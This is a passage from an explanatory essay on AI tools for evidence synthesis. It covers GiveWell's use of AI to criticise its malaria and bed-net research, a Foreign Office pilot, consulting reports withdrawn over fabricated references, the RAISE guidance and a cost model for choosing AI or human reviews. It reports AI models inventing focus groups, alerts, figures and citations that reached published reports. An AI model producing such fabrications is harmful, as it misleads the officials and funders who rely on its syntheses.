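| Malaria vaccines | About 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | Three separate runs | 3 | 0 |
| Bed nets | About 15 | 3 | 1 |

GiveWell already knew about 11 of the 17 problems worth investigating. It had not mentioned those 11 in the documents it supplied or in its public writing, so the models seem to have found them independently. Finding the six new problems took roughly eight hours of staff time.

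The new criticism of the bed net research was that better housing might explain part of the fall in malaria that GiveWell credits to nets. GiveWell doubts that housing has such a simple effect, but shares the broader concern that the places where it funds nets are becoming less like those in the trials. Eighteen of the 23 studies in the meta-analysis it relies on took place before 2000. Since then, housing and mosquito species have changed, and people with electricity go to bed later, so they are exposed to more bites in the evening. GiveWell applies a general adjustment for differences from the trials and plans to review whether it is large enough.

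The models often added invented details to reasonable concerns. Besides the focus groups in Kenya and Malawi, their output included references to World Health Organization alerts about a syphilis drug, but GiveWell could not find those alerts. The models also produced figures without a sound basis, such as a 15% to 25% fall in cost-effectiveness. They could not reliably filter their own output, so the method depended on staff who knew the subject well enough to discard most of it.

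A tool that is right 15% of the time can be worth using to suggest questions, because a bad suggestion takes up only about four minutes of a researcher's time. It is too unreliable to use for answers.

By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that about 30% of the AI's criticisms were useful. With 15 criticisms per report, this would cut the staff time for each useful one from about 33 minutes to 17. But GiveWell had not repeated the test systematically, or measured what its researchers would find by reading the literature for the same 75 minutes. It thought the method was worthwhile for areas it had studied less, such as syphilis, but not for bed nets. Even on syphilis, the AI overview found studies that GiveWell had missed but left out others that GiveWell later found in its own search.

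Red teaming by people has had much larger effects. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* estimates that a 2023 exercise led to about $37 million in grants that GiveWell would not otherwise have made in 2024, and prevented about $20 million in other grants. Together, these equal about 17% of the $340 million it granted. The most important change was to use several sources of data on disease instead of one. GiveWell did not expect AI criticisms to cause major changes to its grants.

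*GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, a reply on an online forum, attributes those limitations to the design of the experiment. Its author divided the work among several AI agents. Some proposed criticisms within a narrow topic, another looked for evidence, another calculated the effect in GiveWell's spreadsheet, and two more argued over whether the criticism held up. On water chlorination, 28 of 31 criticisms survived, with no invented references, and the computing cost about $30.

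The author compares this 90% with GiveWell's 15% to 30%, but the figures measure different things. GiveWell's staff judged whether each criticism was worth their attention, whereas in the reply, the author's own agents decided which criticisms passed. A lenient checker would produce a high score, and the author concedes that the filters may be too permissive. A commenter pointed out that the author seemed to have used a different company's model, which could explain part of any improvement. A fairer test would mix the two sets of criticisms and have GiveWell's water team rate them without knowing which system produced each one.

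The author may still be partly right about the design. A GiveWell researcher replied that the organisation had since built its own multi-agent system, which performed better than its first attempt. In a podcast recorded in August 2026, however, GiveWell still reported "more limited success" in using AI to criticise its research than in using it to catch errors in its cost-effectiveness models. One likely reason is that a person can quickly confirm a flagged error in a formula, while a claim about mosquitoes or clinics takes much longer to check.

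### The Foreign Office pilot

The researchers in the Foreign Office pilot work to much tighter deadlines. They typically have six working days to answer a question from the ministry, often on a new or little-studied topic. Ten of them used AI tools from 2024 and 2025 on 19 products, and Avis and colleagues published the results in May 2026.

Avis and colleagues placed each product on a grid by how easy the tool was to use and how much it helped answer the question. They classed the tools as "superficial" for 11 products, "ideal" for four, "no use" for three and "tolerable" for one. The researchers were happier with the speed than with the quality. Of their comments on speed, 44% were positive and 6% negative, compared with 22% and 28% for quality.

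The finding that the tools were less useful for appraising sources and writing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the pilot's rules restricted both uses. Researchers were not allowed to generate text for their reviews with AI. They also couldn't upload documents, for legal and confidentiality reasons, so the tools couldn't appraise paywalled papers.

The pilot also offers some evidence that AI tools miss research from poorer countries. The academic research assistant favoured well-cited papers, typically by academics in richer countries. Avis and colleagues observed this but did not count the missing studies. It is still a serious fault in a tool that advises a ministry on development.

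These results will soon be out of date. Avis and colleagues cite two researchers who found in 2023 that two-thirds of the papers ChatGPT listed did not exist and advised against using it for research. Two years later, the same pair repeated the test with ChatGPT's deep research feature and strongly recommended it.

The tools cost little. A licence for the academic assistant was £450 per researcher per year, so if a researcher's day costs £300, the licence pays for itself by saving a day and a half a year. The time people spend checking the output and the damage from errors they miss outweigh the licence fee.

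### Published reports with invented references

In October 2025, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies around the world use AI agents. The firm withdrew it in June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). The bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had told the *Financial Times* that the report's descriptions of their AI use were wrong.

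GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined the KPMG report's 45 references. GPTZero sells software that detects invented references, so it has an interest in finding them, but it published its verdict on each one. It judged separately whether the reference was accurate and whether the best matching source supported the text. Combining the two sets of verdicts gives this table:

| Reference | Source supports the text | Supports part of it | Does not support it |
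|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong title, author or date (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |
| Too vague to trace (12) | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

Only one of the five accurate references fully supported the text, compared with 11 of the 28 garbled ones. The sample is small, but there is no sign in it that an accurate reference makes a claim more reliable. The passage on UBS, for example, cited a real article about the bank's use of a Microsoft platform, but the article did not describe AI agents. Software that checked only whether the article existed would have missed the problem.

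GPTZero suspects that KPMG's staff asked an AI research tool for examples of companies using agents and copied its answers without checking them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed which system KPMG used or how extensively.

In July 2025, Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's employment department on the computer system that automates welfare penalties. Accounting Times credits Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, with noticing more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, according to Paoli (2025). CFO Dive reported that Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000.

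In a letter that the government later released, Deloitte explained that its staff had finished the review and then used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the references (Department of Finance, *Deloitte Letter*, 2025). They checked the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Fortune (2025) reported that Deloitte maintained the corrections did not affect its findings, and also described a second case involving the firm in Canada.

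If Deloitte's account is right, the AI tools did not choose the evidence for the conclusions, and the findings could be sound despite the false references. But the account comes from the company at fault, and a reader who finds invented books in the footnotes has good reason to doubt the rest of the report. The case also shows that even a clerical task like formatting can introduce false evidence into a finished report.

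Fabricated references have continued to appear in published work. In August 2026, TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* described them in several reports PwC had published since 2024. Academic reviewers also miss them. GPTZero scanned more than 4,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and reported hundreds of invented citations in at least 53 of them, according to Fortune (2026). Each paper had passed at least three reviewers.

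### Why lost conditions rarely cause a scandal

Anyone can check whether a book exists without understanding its subject, and software can check thousands of references in a day. Some people also have a personal reason to notice a fake. Deloitte's references credited two doubtful books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, whose colleagues know what she has written. Similarly, UBS can recognise a false claim about how it uses AI. Once someone raises a concern, a journalist can confirm the error, and the firm cannot easily defend a nonexistent book as a matter of interpretation.

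Readers seldom notice when an AI synthesis omits a condition under which a result was obtained. Suppose a report says that a water treatment reduces diarrhoea but omits that staff visited the households every week. Every reference works, the percentage matches the paper, and the report doesn't misrepresent anyone who is likely to read it and object. To find the error, someone has to open the paper, notice the visits and realise that the planned programme won't include them. If the programme then reduces diarrhoea less than expected, its managers may blame poor delivery, bad luck or the local water and never suspect the synthesis.

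Public scandals are a poor guide to which errors are common, because they involve the errors that are easiest to prove. An organisation that responds by checking whether its references exist will avoid embarrassment, but its conclusions may be no more reliable.

### What the professional rules require

The main guidance for reviewers is RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). It began as a single paper in September 2024 and grew to three in the summer of 2025, covering how to use AI, build and evaluate tools, and choose between them. Thomas and Hair report in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* that the team has since updated the guidance twice and submitted it to a journal. In their slides, which cite work from April 2026, they recommend that a committee of the US National Academies adopt the same expectations in its updated standards.

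Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all publish reviews, endorsed RAISE's aims in a joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (2025). The statement holds reviewers responsible for their synthesis, including the decision to use AI. Cochrane adds that they must report this use openly and ensure it does not compromise the rigour of their methods. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments, took a similar position in 2024. It expects companies that submit evidence to declare and justify their use of AI, and to use it to support rather than replace human judgement.

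Thomas and Hair distinguish between validating a tool and verifying its output. For screening, data extraction and quality ratings, a team should validate the tool within the review itself, for example by comparing its decisions with people's on a sample of records. For draft text or a translated search query, a person should verify the output directly. This division is sensible because a person can easily read a page of text, but rechecking 10,000 rejected abstracts would remove the benefit of using the tool.

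Validation within a single review is often imprecise, however. If a screening tool keeps all of the eligible studies in a random sample of *n*, the team can be 95% confident that its true recall is at least:

0.05^(1/n)

If a screening tool finds all 59 eligible studies in a test, reviewers can be 95% confident that it finds at least 95% of such studies. If the test has only 20 eligible studies, that lower limit falls to 86%, so the tool might be missing one study in seven. Many reviews have fewer than 59 eligible studies, and a team that has already found them all no longer needs the tool. Reviewers therefore have to rely partly on tests from other reviews, where the abstracts may have been easier to screen.

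After considering the evidence, a team following RAISE decides whether to use the tool, use it with extra safeguards, or not use it. The guidance does not specify how accurate a tool must be, and Thomas and Hair acknowledge that the field has not agreed on a threshold. They ask reviewers to consider how much harm an error could do and how closely people will supervise the tool.

These expectations include human oversight, so an AI-only review would not meet them. But they apply to people who write evidence syntheses for publication. An official who pastes a deep research agent's answer into a briefing has no protocol or journal editor, and no duty under RAISE to report the use of AI, although the briefing may influence more spending than a published review.

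### A rule for choosing between AI and people

How accurate a synthesis needs to be depends on the decision. Let *C* be the full cost of producing a synthesis, including any checking, and *q* the chance that it contains a material error, meaning one that leads to a worse decision. Let *L* be the average loss if that happens. The expected total cost is C + qL, so AI is the better choice if:

C_AI + q_AI × L < C_human + q_human × L

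If AI is cheaper but more likely to make a material error, this becomes:

L < (C_human − C_AI) ÷ (q_AI − q_human)

Suppose a human review costs $40,000 and has a 10% chance of a material error, while an AI synthesis costs $4,000, including checking, and has a 20% chance. The AI synthesis saves $36,000 but adds 10 percentage points of risk, so it is the better choice if an error would cost less than $36,000 / 0.10 = $360,000.

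The formula applies only when both differences are positive. If AI is more expensive and less accurate, it is never the better choice. If it is cheaper and at least as accurate, it is the better choice whatever the stakes, and this may already be true for some steps of a review. An organisation can also apply the rule to each step separately, for example by using AI for screening and people for the conclusions.

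*L* is usually smaller than the programme's budget. If a mistaken synthesis leads a ministry to spend $5 million on a programme that does 70% as much good as the best alternative, the loss is $1.5 million. That is well above $360,000, so in this example the ministry should pay for the human review. An error that leads it to reject a good programme can cause an equally large loss, although that loss won't appear in the accounts.

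The hardest quantity to estimate is the difference in risk. Most of the error rates that researchers have measured cannot serve as *q*, because many errors would not change a decision. A paragraph that contradicts a Cochrane review on a minor outcome counts as a failure in a benchmark but may do no harm in practice. It is therefore wise to try a range of values:

| Extra chance of a material error with AI | Use AI if an error would cost less than |
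|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | $1.8 million |
| 5 percentage points | $720,000 |
| 10 percentage points | $360,000 |
| 20 percentage points | $180,000 |

If an organisation knows only that the difference is between 2 and 20 points, it can still use AI for decisions with less than $180,000 at stake and people for decisions with more than $1.8 million at stake. It needs a better estimate only for the decisions in between.

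Users can also choose whether to check a synthesis. Suppose the same AI synthesis would cost $500 without checking and have a 30% chance of containing a material error. The table shows the expected total cost of each option, with the lowest in each row in bold.

| Loss from an error | AI, unchecked | AI, checked | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | **$6,500** | $8,000 | $42,000 |
| $200,000 | $60,500 | **$44,000** | $60,000 |
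| $2 million | $600,500 | $404,000 | **$240,000** |

With these figures, checking is worth paying for if an error would cost more than $35,000. But the 20% figure holds only if the checking works. If automation bias leads the checker to approve almost everything, the organisation pays $4,000 and still faces most of the 30% risk.

### Reversible and urgent decisions

An organisation that can reverse a decision loses only what it spends before it discovers the error, plus the cost of changing course. Suppose a charity plans to spend $1 million evenly over five years on a programme that would be worthless if the synthesis were wrong. If nobody will discover the error, *L* is $1 million, and the rule favours the human review. If an evaluation will reveal the error after a year, *L* falls to $200,000 plus the cost of closing the programme, and the checked AI synthesis becomes the better choice.

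This reasoning fails if the monitoring cannot detect the error. Evidence Action could have closed its chlorine dispensers in Malawi at any time, but its surveys overstated how many people used them. Before treating a decision as reversible, an organisation should identify the measurement that would change its mind and check that it is reliable. GiveWell is funding blood tests in Burkina Faso to help show whether caregivers give children the second and third doses of malaria medicine at home. Without the tests, GiveWell would have to rely on what caregivers report.

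In urgent cases, the cost of a human review includes the harm from waiting. If an outbreak response would lose $100,000 in benefits for each month of delay, and a human review would take three months longer, the delay adds $300,000 to the cost of the review. This raises the threshold in the main example from $360,000 to $3.36 million ($336,000 / 0.10).

The Foreign Office's researchers usually answer a question with six days of work, and few decisions are too urgent for that. A two-year Cochrane review is therefore not the only alternative to a 20-minute AI report. When a decision cannot wait, the organisation can act on a checked AI synthesis and begin a fuller review at the same time, choosing a first step it can undo.

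### When the alternative is no review

Many small charities and local governments would never commission a $40,000 review, so they are really choosing between an AI synthesis and their existing beliefs. AI is then worth using if:

(q_none − q_AI) × L > C_AI

Here *q_none* is the chance of a material error without any synthesis. If it is 35%, and a checked AI synthesis reduces it to 20% for $4,000, the synthesis is worthwhile when an error would cost more than about $27,000. This test is much easier to pass than the comparison with a human review, and it is the best argument for AI syntheses on neglected questions.

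Errors are also hardest to catch on these questions. GiveWell got the most from AI in the areas it had studied least, but it still had specialists who could recognise an invented focus group or a criticism of data GiveWell had not used. A district office with no water specialist has more to gain from the synthesis but is less able to judge it.

An AI synthesis can also be worse than no synthesis. An official who knows they have no evidence may start with a small pilot, while one who has read a confidently worded report with 30 citations may go straight to a national programme. *L* is then larger with the synthesis than without it, and the formula above overstates the benefit. A table of the conditions under which each finding was obtained would reduce this risk.

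### Many organisations using the same system

The rule treats each decision separately, but organisations that use the same AI system may make correlated errors. Suppose ten agencies ask the same question, and each has a 20% chance of a wrong answer. On average, two will be wrong whether or not their errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten will be wrong is about one in ten million, and the agencies' disagreement will probably prompt someone to investigate. If all ten receive the same answer, there is a 20% chance that every agency is wrong and none sees a reason for doubt.

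Separate decisions can also lead the group to spend too little on accuracy. If an error would cost each of the ten agencies $200,000, each will prefer the checked AI synthesis, at an expected total cost of $44,000 per agency, or $440,000 altogether. If they shared one human review instead, the expected total cost would be $40,000 + 0.10 × $2 million = $240,000, which is $200,000 less. Funders should therefore pay for careful human reviews of questions that many organisations share, and reserve AI syntheses for questions that only one or two are asking.

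A shared human review can spread an error as widely as a shared AI system can, as happened with reviews that included the retracted trials of hydroxyethyl starch. But a human review publishes its methods and list of studies, so another team can challenge it, as happened with deworming. Agencies that rely on an AI system could gain some of the same protection by publishing their questions, the dates of their searches and the sources behind each conclusion.

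Different AI systems may not give independent answers, because they may all read the same web page. GPTZero found claims from a single KPMG report, since withdrawn, in trade publications, a Czech newspaper and the answers of two AI chatbots. GPTZero's chief executive calls these "secondary hallucinations", according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*.
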